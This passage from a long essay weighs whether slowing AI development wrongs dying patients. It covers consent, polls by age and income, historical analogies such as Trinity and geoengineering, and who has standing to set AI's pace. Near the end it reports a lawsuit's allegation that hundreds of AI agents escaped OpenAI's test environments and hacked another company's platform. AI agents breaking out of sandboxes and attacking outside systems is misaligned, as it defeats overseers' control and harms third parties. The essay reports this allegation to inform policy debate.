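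A court has considered whether delaying a drug is like preventing a rescue. Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old American student, died of cancer in 2001 after failing to get experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help. Her father founded a patients' group, which made that comparison when it sued the FDA for the right of dying people to buy drugs that had passed the first safety tests. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because nobody yet knew whether such drugs would save anyone. That reason applies even more strongly to drugs that AI might discover in ten years. In 2018, however, Congress let some dying patients try experimental drugs without the FDA's permission.

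But Burroughs wanted to risk her own life. That is a strong argument for giving a dying patient an experimental pill, but a much weaker one for building superintelligence, because everyone else would have to take the risk with her. A closer comparison would be a treatment made from a live virus that could cure the patient but might start a deadly epidemic. No responsible regulator would approve it just because the patient had agreed.

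The complaint about visible and invisible victims also applies differently to AI than to drugs. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to blame the officials who had allowed it, so fear of blame gives them less reason for caution than it gives drug regulators. But after a smaller disaster, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down hospitals, officials might well restrict AI too much and ignore the patients who lost treatments as a result.

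### What remains of "murder"

Andreessen used the word "murder" for deaths that faster AI would have prevented. Murder normally requires an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or an extreme disregard for human life. People who want slower AI don't intend anyone's death. At worst they prevent some people from being saved, because they think the attempt endangers everyone else. Few people would call Frances Kelsey a murderer for holding back thalidomide, and she would not have been one even if the drug had turned out to be safe.

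Avoiding that word doesn't excuse a careless slowdown, though. The philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who each want their young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Most people think Jones is just as bad. Supporters of a slowdown have no such motive, but officials who kept one going after good evidence had shown the danger to be imaginary would bear heavy responsibility for the deaths that followed, even though they had only let people die.

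The same standard applies to developers. A chief executive who releases a product despite believing it has a 10% chance of killing everyone doesn't intend any deaths either. But criminal law often punishes people who knowingly take unjustified risks with other people's lives, and it hardly ever punishes anyone for being slow to find a cure. So even if "murder" is too strong a word for a campaigner who asks for a pause, it may not be too strong for a developer who takes that risk.

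### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger would of course say no.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, OpenAI's next model at the time. He writes that the driver at least asked, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at risk. Using or buying a chatbot doesn't supply the missing consent, because a customer can accept a risk only for herself. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the essay's date, and no catastrophe followed. That is very weak evidence about the risk, since a driver who took a 1% risk would also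 usually land safely.

Häggström mentions two more differences between the cases. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and there is far more to gain and far more to lose with AI than in the taxi. He thinks both differences strengthen the case for restraint. It is less clear that the second does, because five minutes is worth almost nothing to the people in his taxi, while many patients could die waiting for AI.

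Suppose one of the four people in the car is having a heart attack, and waiting for the bridge would raise her chance of dying by five percentage points. Jumping causes 0.04 deaths on average and waiting causes 0.05. Jumping raises the sick passenger's chance of survival by four points and lowers everyone else's by one. It would save lives on average, but most people would still expect the driver to ask the other two passengers before risking their lives. A developer could likewise be right that a launch would save lives and still need permission.

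Someone who accepts a given total risk of extinction from AI also hasn't consented to running that risk again every few months. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would pass 50% with the 35th release. The real risks would not be independent, since a safe release teaches developers something about the next one.

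Häggström doesn't set his own limit on acceptable risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls a lot for a single product. But he doesn't think this settles where the limit should be, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses. He thinks the present risk is a double-digit percentage, well above any limit he would accept, and that developers have to show otherwise.

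### A veto for everyone

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains the risks and the patient can refuse. If a patient refuses an operation, other patients can still have it. A decision about superintelligence applies to everyone, so individuals can't choose separately.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that attempts to apply the medical idea of informed consent to engineering, land use and business have failed. Häggström explains the difficulty as a dilemma. If every affected person has a veto, nobody can carry out a project that affects many people. If people have no veto, they can't opt out, so Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to call the result informed consent.

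*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, makes the same point about theories that base morality on an agreement among all members of society. If the agreement has to be real, each person gets a veto over any action that puts them at risk. If each person independently has a 99.9% chance of accepting a new railway, the chance that everyone accepts it is about 37% for a thousand people, but less than 1 in 20,000 for ten thousand people.

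An absolute veto would also stop people from doing ordinary things, because almost everything carries some risk for somebody. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a related problem for the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A trip to the shops might delay another driver by a few seconds and, through a long chain of events, lead to a death decades later. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, people should apparently do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that the stricter standard applies only when an action raises somebody's risk, judged beforehand. A trip to the shops is as likely to prevent a distant death as to cause one. Launching a system that experts think might kill everyone clearly raises people's risk, so the stricter standard would still apply to its developer.

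### Exchange, hypothetical agreement and votes

Hansson's own approach relies on fair exchange. In *The Ethics of Risk*, he starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, but allows other considerations to override it. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from a system that lets people drive. For Hansson, justice also requires that people have equal influence over the risks they share.

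Current AI development doesn't meet that standard, because many people share the danger but have no influence over it and no assurance of the benefits. A binding promise of medicine and income from AI, and some say over its development, would make the exchange fairer. A slowdown can also fail to meet the standard. A woman with a year to live loses a chance of treatment for the sake of safety that will mostly benefit other people. She is owed something in return, such as money for research on her disease or a place in a trial.

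Another approach is to consider what people would agree to under fair conditions. Suppose you had to choose a launch date without knowing who you were, and had an equal chance of being anyone now alive. You would face the average death rate, so a year's delay would be worth accepting if it cut a 20% launch risk by about half a percentage point, the break-even figure for the world average. This treats the patient and the child impartially, but people disagree about the values the figure depends on.

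Hypothetical consent also doesn't replace actual consent. If a neighbour would have sold you his car for a fair price, you still can't take it and leave the money on the doorstep. Doctors presume that an unconscious patient would want an emergency operation, but they can't once she has woken up and refused. Most of the world's eight billion people are able to give or refuse consent, so somebody could ask them.

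One of Bostrom's readers objected that in his comparison with surgery, a planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that working out the consequences can help her decide. He expects the real decision about AI to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor as legitimate as it could be, and he is more interested in how people might influence it. His expectation is realistic, but it doesn't give anyone permission to launch.

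Häggström wants collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks this would be necessary even without a catastrophe, because success would also transform work and the rest of society. In his reply to Bostrom, he accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority instead.

By Hansson's standard, a majority vote still isn't informed consent, because the losers can't opt out. It gives a different kind of permission, in that people who lose a fair vote usually have to accept the result, although most democracies also protect minorities from some decisions. At today's death rate, about 4% of people now alive will die in the next five years, so the dying would be a small minority in any such vote and could easily lose to healthy people who would rather wait.

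### Trinity and geoengineering

People have taken risks on behalf of the whole world before. In July 1945, the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test. Some of its scientists had wondered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and end life on Earth. Three physicists who studied the problem concluded that this was very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable".

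That sentence is less damning than Häggström makes it look. The report dates from 1946, after the test, so the people who went ahead in 1945 hadn't read it. They had earlier calculations that pointed to the same conclusion, and later physics has confirmed that the atmosphere could not have ignited. But they decided for everyone, in secret. Häggström notices very similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which described the model as probably unable to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for more research into such risks. The resemblance would matter less if AI researchers could calculate the danger from known laws, as the physicists largely could.

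The Trinity test harmed people through radioactive fallout, which drifted over ranches and villages in New Mexico where residents had received no warning. In 2025, eighty years after the test, Congress extended compensation to people who had lived in the state during the period of nuclear testing and later developed certain cancers.

Häggström thinks geoengineering may be the closest comparison to superintelligence. One proposal is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This would affect everyone and might change the rainfall that some farmers depend on, but without it more people might die from heat. Either choice would affect people who never agreed to it, as would speeding up or slowing AI.

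In 2021, Harvard scientists planned a balloon flight in northern Sweden to test equipment for solar geoengineering research, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them, and the flight never took place. The council had a fair complaint about the larger project, but its objection helped to stop a harmless test that might have led to better evidence. A strict consent rule for AI could hold back safety research in the same way, because only careful researchers would ask permission and the rest would carry on without it.

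### Nobody asked the sick either

All these arguments seem to require consent for a slowdown as well. As Bostrom stresses, people will die whichever path the world takes. If launching without the permission of the healthy is wrong, then keeping treatment from the dying without their permission looks wrong too. If everyone had a veto over both, one healthy person could block the launch and one patient could block the delay, so no policy would be permissible.

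Supporters of a slowdown often reply that survivors can end a mistaken pause, but nobody can undo an extinction. This is a good reason for humanity as a whole to try waiting first, provided the pause really can end. But at the present rate, about 310 million people will die in the next five years. Faster AI might have saved some of them, and for those people the delay would be as irreversible as a catastrophe.

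Compensation creates a similar difficulty. A company that pollutes a river can pay the people downstream, but nobody would be left to pay after an extinction, and people who die during a delay can't be paid afterwards. Payment would have to come in advance. If a life is valued at $10 million, as in America, paying everyone on Earth to accept a 1% risk of death would cost about $820 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. At the same value per life, compensation for the high estimate of lung cancer deaths from a one-year delay would cost about $8 trillion. Poorer people might accept less, but no AI company could buy everyone's consent to a 1% risk. A government that slowed AI would have a much better chance of offering patients something worthwhile, such as better care now or more money for trials.

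The best reply is that putting people in danger needs more justification than failing to help them. This reply is strongest when a company delays its own model, since the company doesn't owe anyone a cure by a particular date. It is weaker when a government stops other people from helping, as Barnett's surgeon example suggests. Kamm's driver example partly addresses that weakness. Patients can fairly demand help that endangers nobody else, but their claim is much weaker when the help would put everyone's life at risk.

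In Bostrom's model, risk must fall by half a point to justify a year's delay if all deaths count equally. If a death that delay fails to prevent counts half as much as a death that a launch causes, the required fall is about 0.2 points. If it counts a fifth as much, the required fall is about 0.05 points. Nobody has a good way to choose the fraction. But even someone who gives much less weight to deaths from delay has to show that the slowdown reduces the danger, because some patients would still die as a result of a pause that achieved nothing.

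So the lack of consent is a reason for caution on both sides, and a government can't decide between them on that basis alone. It counts more heavily against the launch, because the launch would expose everyone to a new danger they couldn't refuse. The difference shrinks as the launch becomes safer, and if the risk were very low, the patients would have the stronger complaint.

### Children and people not yet born

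About two billion people are under fifteen and can't give informed consent, so adults have to decide for them. A parent can refuse a dangerous treatment for herself because of her beliefs, but courts can overrule her if she refuses one that her child needs. Adults have to consider the child's interests and can't simply apply their own taste for risk.

American rules on medical research show what this might require. Researchers may normally expose children to more than a small risk only if the study could benefit them directly and is at least as good for them as the alternatives. Superintelligence could meet the first condition, because it could benefit a child enormously. But a healthy five-year-old has the alternative of waiting for a safer launch. If she has 74 years left to live and the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, her best wait in Bostrom's first timing model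 is about six years. A realistic childhood death rate would make it longer. A child with an incurable cancer would have reason to hurry. Parents choosing for their own children would therefore disagree, much as adults do when choosing for themselves.

Nobody can consult people who don't yet exist. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that the debate over whether future generations would consent to inherited genetic changes is confused, and that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. AI raises a more extreme version of this problem, because if it caused extinction, the people who would have been born later would never exist and so would have no wishes to override.

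Many people think it would be wrong to risk humanity's future so that one generation might escape death, and several readers of Bostrom's paper raised this objection. One of them imagined earlier generations making the same choice. If each of the last ten had taken a 20% chance of extinction in the hope of ending ageing, and the cure had failed every time, humanity would have had only about an 11% chance of surviving until now. Bostrom answered that governments already give people alive today far more weight than future generations, for instance by leaving large debts for later generations to repay. That is true, but those debts don't prevent later generations from existing, as extinction would.

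## What the sick, the old and the poor say about the pace of AI

The sick, the old and the poor can say what they want, unlike people who don't yet exist. The charge against safety advocates assumes that a slowdown would hurt these groups most. Bostrom argues that they have reason to want superintelligence sooner, but whether they do want it sooner is a separate question.

The charge against people who want slower AI usually combines the claim that they are healthy and well off with the claim that this makes them wrong. We can check the first claim, but the second could be false even if the first were true of every safety advocate.

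### Who wants AI to slow down

The first claim is partly true of people who work on AI safety. The effective altruism movement has supplied much of the field's money and staff, and surveys of the movement have found that most respondents are young and have university degrees. Several of the chief executives who called for slower progress in September 2026 are billionaires.

But most people who think AI is moving too fast don't work in the field. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that in a poll of 2,140 American adults that September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. He expects self-driving trucks to take jobs, including his own, and extinction isn't his main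 worry.

Some of the best-known advocates of speed are also rich. Fortune described Andreessen in 2023 as a billionaire and a partner in an influential venture capital firm, and that firm invests in AI companies. Executives also make many of the promises about cures. The Argument, the magazine that published Demsas's essay, lists several, including Hassabis's statement that AI could help "cure all disease". Greg Brockman of OpenAI promoted a story about a man who used ChatGPT to help create a vaccine for his dog's cancer. If wealth and a personal stake discredit the case for caution, they discredit the case for speed too. The objection would apply to both of Hassabis's positions, since he also supported the direction of the September call.

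### A professor at high risk of cancer

The accusation does not apply well to Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. At 20, she learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Soon afterwards she met Dario Amodei, then a researcher working on early cancer screening, who became her mentor.

In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, Pierson writes that she hoped GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would be a disappointment. She hoped this despite her own risk of cancer. She was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. One in four women with her mutation gets breast cancer by the age of 40, and her mother got it at 45.

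Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, because the data are limited and trials have to go slowly. She also thinks scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, won its creators a Nobel Prize but has not revolutionised drug development. Her students now describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code.

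Pierson is sure that AI will contribute to a cure for cancer, and would cheer for more powerful systems if that were all they did. As an example of the risks they also bring, she cites Anthropic's release of its model Fable 5. Anthropic stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology because it feared that people would use it to make biological weapons. For a while, this made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Within days the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson concludes that she would wait longer for medical gains if this gave society more time to deal with AI's effects on work, inequality, surveillance, war and people's sense of meaning.

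A year's delay would raise her chance of dying of breast cancer by about 0.25 percentage points if her risk of getting it is about 2.5% a year, one cancer in five would kill her, and AI has an even chance of eventually producing a way to prevent the disease. That is a real sacrifice, but much smaller than the essay's title suggests, because she doubts that the cure is close. Someone who shared her values but expected a cure next year might want AI to go faster.

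Pierson can accept this risk for herself, but not for a woman whose cancer has already spread. Pierson also has good doctors, while a woman in Malawi with the same mutation may never find out she has it. The essay shows that someone with a strong medical interest in AI can still want it to slow down, but it isn't evidence of what other patients want.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". If he is right, a delay does little to prevent a loss of control, and patients die during it for almost no benefit. This is a serious objection to anyone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control, but a weaker one to Pierson, because governments and companies could use AI they fully control for surveillance or war.

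Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that the promise of a cure doesn't address what people fear, which is losing their agency and purpose. That may explain why such promises persuade so few people. But a patient with six months to live could reasonably put staying alive first.

### Patients who have asked for speed

Patients have often campaigned for speed, though usually in access to drugs rather than in AI development. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. The Abigail Alliance, founded by Abigail Burroughs's father, later made the same demand in court.

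People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, usually die within two to five years of their first symptoms. After a small trial of a drug called Relyvrio had promising results, many of them pressed the FDA to approve it, and the agency did in 2022. A larger trial found no benefit, and the maker withdrew the drug in 2024. The patients may still have been right to ask, because many of them would have died before the larger trial ended.

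Patients also disagree with one another. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former members of the 1988 protest movement, urged the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new HIV drug. The group wanted a larger trial to find out whether the drug kept people alive. Other activists, some of them also living with HIV, were angry at the prospect of waiting.

These campaigns are good evidence that many dying people will accept a lot of uncertainty to get a treatment sooner. But the ALS patients, like Burroughs, were asking to risk only their own lives, so their campaign doesn't show that they would want a company to build superintelligence quickly.

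### Do older people want faster AI?

If old people's opinions matched the interests Bostrom describes, support for faster AI would rise with age. In most American polls it doesn't.

A Harris poll in May 2025 asked people to choose between slow, careful AI development and faster breakthroughs with mistakes along the way (AURN News, *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, 2025; Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). Baby boomers were the most likely to choose slow development. YouGov (2026) also found that the oldest Americans were the most likely to think AI was moving too fast. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) asked about concern and excitement instead of pace, and found a gap of 32 percentage points between the youngest and oldest voters.

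Age made almost no difference to views on the pace of AI in the largest of these surveys. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Their companion report, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), found that between 61% and 65% of every age group thought it was advancing too quickly.

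| Survey | Americans asked | Answer | Everyone | Youngest group | Oldest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios, May 2025 | 2,123 adults | Develop AI slowly, even if that delays breakthroughs | 77% | 74% | 91% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 61–65% | 61–65% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Adults | AI is moving too fast | 71% | 64% | 79% |
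| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 41% | 73% |

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in a poll of 1,001 registered voters, with those under 30 more likely than those over 65 to favour a slower pace. Respondents chose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. When Fox News, which had commissioned the poll, asked voters a month later only whether the use of AI was moving too fast, the over-65s were more likely than the under-30s to say yes. Older voters may just care more about competing with China.

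So there is little sign that old people want AI to develop faster. But many of them may not know that some people think AI might slow ageing, and those who haven't heard this haven't decided against it. Gottfried and colleagues found that only 20% of Americans over 65 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 66% of those under 30. When asked how AI would affect them personally over the next twenty years, 17% of the over-65s expected a positive effect and 29% weren't sure.

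Nearly half of people under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 35% of those over 65. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of young adults who think AI does more harm than good rose 11 points in a year, to 47%.

### Do poorer people?

There is less evidence on income, and much of it is old or indirect. A 2019 report by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, found that Americans earning more than $100,000 a year were slightly more supportive of developing AI than those on the lowest incomes, even after adjustment for age, education and other traits. Stevens Institute of Technology (2023) found that AI's biggest supporters were well-educated millennial men who earned over $100,000. But Clearer Thinking tested a dozen traits, including age and household income, and singled out only two, being a woman and being spiritual, as predictors of concern about AI.

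The 2026 YouGov poll compared the views of income groups on jobs but not on the pace of AI. It found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs their families relied on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes. Yet in the poll that Balara describes, people earning less than $50,000 were less likely than others to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor.

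None of this suggests that poorer Americans are impatient for AI, and it isn't clear that faster AI would be in their interest. A warehouse worker without savings could lose her job to it years before it produced a drug she needed, and she might lose her health insurance too.

### Opinion in poorer countries

Views of AI vary among poorer countries. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of people in Brazil and the United States were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 19% in India. In Nigeria, 20% were more excited than concerned, twice the American share. Across the 25 countries, older people, people with less education and those who used the internet less were particularly likely to be concerned.

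That last pattern is the opposite of what the self-interest argument predicts, but the survey covered AI in daily life, not how fast companies should develop it. Many people also knew little about AI. Futurism reports that in the same survey, 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard a lot about it, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France.

People in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States to regulate AI, according to The National (2025). They may care more about who controls AI than about its pace, and the argument that America must hurry to beat China would probably not persuade many of them.

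### What their governments ask for

Governments in poorer countries mostly ask for a share of AI and say much less about the speed of frontier development. The African Union's July 2024 AI strategy concentrates on using AI for development and on building up African data, skills and computing power. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a declaration proposing a $60 billion AI fund. More than 140 countries co-sponsored a 2024 United Nations resolution, introduced by China, on helping developing countries build and use AI. India hosted the main international AI summit of 2026 and made wider access to AI resources one of its themes.

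Some of these governments also want rules. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would put stricter duties on developers of high-risk systems. A government can, without contradiction, want cheap access to today's models, limits on dangerous ones and no change in the pace of frontier training.

A strict international halt could conflict with these plans. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require monitoring of any computing centre with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Even a modest national centre in Kenya would exceed that limit, and Kenya's government might object to inspections by a coalition led by the United States and China.

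A government's position is weak evidence of what its poorest citizens want. A minister who asks for a data centre isn't poor, and a farmer without electricity may need a clinic more.

### What the polls don't ask

People are usually asked about the pace of AI without being told that a delay might have drawbacks, which makes it easy to say that AI is moving too fast.

Some pollsters do mention a drawback of slowing AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% put speed first. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead. These results make it harder to dismiss support for caution as thoughtless.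 But falling behind China is a different harm from dying of cancer, and "breakthroughs", the word in the Harris poll, could mean better phones rather than medical treatments. The Harris question also described the slow option as getting it right the first time, which few people would oppose.

A survey question about the real tradeoff would have to include both the deaths a delay could cause and the deaths it could prevent. For instance, a pollster could ask whether people would accept a year's delay that led to 18,000 more deaths from lung cancer but cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. The answers would still depend on whether people believed the numbers.

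Poll results also depend heavily on the options people are given. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a campaign group's poll of 2,000 adults, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. This suggests that many people who would choose a pause over no rules would rather have safety standards. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) also describes people who want more oversight but are torn about how far it should go. In that survey, 40% were excited about AI and 23% were concerned.

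Quinnipiac University (2025) found that Americans expected AI to help medicine, but 44% thought it would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. People asked about the pace of AI may also be thinking of their grandchildren or parents, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether they have their family's interests or their own in mind.

Polls also include very few people who are dying. About one American adult in ninety dies each year, so a sample of 2,140 should contain about 24 people in their last year of life, and some of them would be too ill to answer. Even if all 24 replied, the margin of error for the group would be about 20 percentage points. Age is a poor substitute for health, because most 70-year-olds are not dying and some 40-year-olds are. To find out what the dying want, researchers would have to survey people in cancer wards and hospices.

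The very poor are just as hard to reach. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 21,000 adults for Google in 21 countries, including India and Nigeria, but interviewed them online, which excluded people without internet access. Pew's survey covered 25 countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, but none that the World Bank classes as low-income, so it left out people in countries such as Malawi and Niger.

### What a speaker's position can show

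Whether a claim about AI is true doesn't depend on who makes it. A 25-year-old actuary can correctly calculate the death rate of 85-year-olds. If a healthy millionaire says that delaying AI by a year would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the claim needs the same evidence as it would if a cancer patient had made it.

People have more reason to consider who is making a claim when they can't check it themselves. This applies equally to a chief executive who reports that an unreleased model has passed its safety tests and to a safety group that raises money by publishing alarming results.

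People also tend to overlook harms that won't affect them. Someone who has never been seriously ill may propose a ten-year pause without wondering who would die in that time, and an investor may dismiss a 2% risk of catastrophe because a 98% chance of success sounds good. Knowing this helps a critic look for what an argument leaves out, but the critic still has to find it. The estimates of deaths from a delay, for example, would be no more or less accurate if Andreessen had made them.

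The complaint about fairness doesn't depend on who proposes the slowdown either. An 80-year-old who missed out on a treatment because of a five-year pause would be no better off if other 80-year-olds had campaigned for the pause.

Giving extra weight to people who argue against their own interests, as Pierson seems to, works best when those interests are clear. Amodei's call for slower progress could reduce Anthropic's sales, but it could also protect the company's position if new competitors had to slow down too, so it is hard to tell whether he is arguing against his interests. Pierson's medical interest is clearer, and her essay is good evidence of how one person at high risk of cancer weighs an earlier cure against the dangers of faster AI progress. Another woman with the same mutation could weigh them differently, especially if she already had cancer.

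## Who is entitled to decide

Two women with the same cancer mutation may disagree about how fast AI should advance, but somebody else will set the pace for both of them. A person or body has *standing to decide* if entitled to make a choice that binds others.

### Tests for a legitimate decider

The decider should answer to the people its choice affects, meaning they can remove or overrule it. It should know enough to judge both how dangerous AI is and how many people would die because of a delay. It should have no large private stake in the result and be able to notice and correct its mistakes. It also has to be able to enforce its choice, because a pause that rivals ignore could still harm patients without making anyone safer.

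These tests conflict. The people who know most about frontier models mostly work for the companies that sell them, and a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt would be hard to remove if it made a mistake.

| Candidate | Answers to | Knowledge | Private stake | Correcting mistakes | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI company | Its shareholders | Best on its own models, weak on patients | Very large | Can end a pause at any time | Only over itself |
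| National government | Its own citizens, if they can vote | Relies on what companies disclose | Tax revenue and national power | New laws and elections | Within its borders |
| US and China together | At most a fifth of humanity | Better, if they inspect each other | Each wants to lead | Needs both to agree | Over most frontier AI |
| United Nations | Governments | Can call on experts | Small | Slow | Very weak |
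| Court | The law | What the parties prove | None | Appeals | Over companies within its reach |
| Referendum | One country's voters | Varies with the campaign | Voters' own interests | Another vote | Through the government |
| Citizens' assembly | Nobody directly | Good after weeks of hearings | Small | Can meet again | None |

### A say for everyone affected

A maxim of Roman law held that what touches all should be approved by all. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form, in which everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in that government. Under this *all-affected principle*, a town shouldn't vote to dump its sewage in a river unless the people downstream can vote too.

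Who is affected by a decision depends on what the voters choose. If a town can build either a school or a chemical plant, people downwind have something to lose only if it picks the plant, so nobody can list the affected voters until the vote is over. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the list should therefore include anyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepted that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Such a list is reasonable for superintelligence, even if it sounds absurd for a school, because either a launch or a halt could change everyone's life.

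Nobody knows how to hold a global vote on how fast to develop AI. According to V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, nearly three-quarters of the world's people live under autocracies. Their governments could dictate or invent the result, and children couldn't vote.

People also disagree about whether the votes should be equal. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have power in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose AI could either kill everyone now or give everyone ten extra years. A five-year-old with 74 years left has 84 years at stake and an eighty-year-old with 9 years left has 19, so the child's interests would get more than four times the weight. If a successful launch would instead give each of them 1,400 years, their stakes would be the same. People who expect that much from superintelligence therefore have little reason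 to object to one person, one vote.

Some philosophers would give a say only to people who have to obey a decision. On this view, Kenyans should get a vote on a treaty that limited computing centres in Kenya, but not on an American company's launch of an AI system, because the launch wouldn't require them to do anything. The view is hard to accept if the launch could kill them.

### Companies decide by default

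No American law makes a company ask permission before it trains a frontier model, so the companies choose the pace. In 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model without a vote by anyone outside the company. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson then said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The judge still hadn't ruled in mid-November. Patients who thought these pauses too long and people who thought them too short had nobody to appeal to.

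The companies know more about their models than anyone else, but don't always know what the models are doing. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's protected test environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. Walker and Lotz's *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general considers OpenAI unable to regulate its own technology properly.

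Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as personal reasons for wanting an earlier launch, and a company's leaders may have all three. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' returns. But under Delaware law only shareholders, not the wider public, can sue to enforce that duty.

Fear of paying damages also cannot make a company careful enough. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's November 2026 filing for investors, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If courts valued a life at $10 million, 100,000 deaths would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion, and it would lose no more money if the disaster killed a billion people.

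### What national governments can claim

Americans can at least vote their government out. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Democrats won back control of Congress in November and are stressing the need to regulate AI. This makes bills that stood little chance in September more likely to pass, though President Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

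Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Whether Congress blocks a dangerous model affects the safety of Nigerians, but they can't vote for its members, so it has no electoral reason to count their deaths. The US government also has its own stake, since the leading country gains military and economic power. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, a news article that shares its title with the employees' statement, reports that Trump refused to consider a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

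China's government can act for 17% of humanity, but its citizens can't vote it out. A deal between China and the United States would leave out nearly four-fifths of the world's people, and most of the rest would have no way to reject it.

### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

China first responded to the September calls by accusing the American companies of "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Amodei had written in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, so officials in Beijing had grounds to see his plan as a way to keep America ahead.

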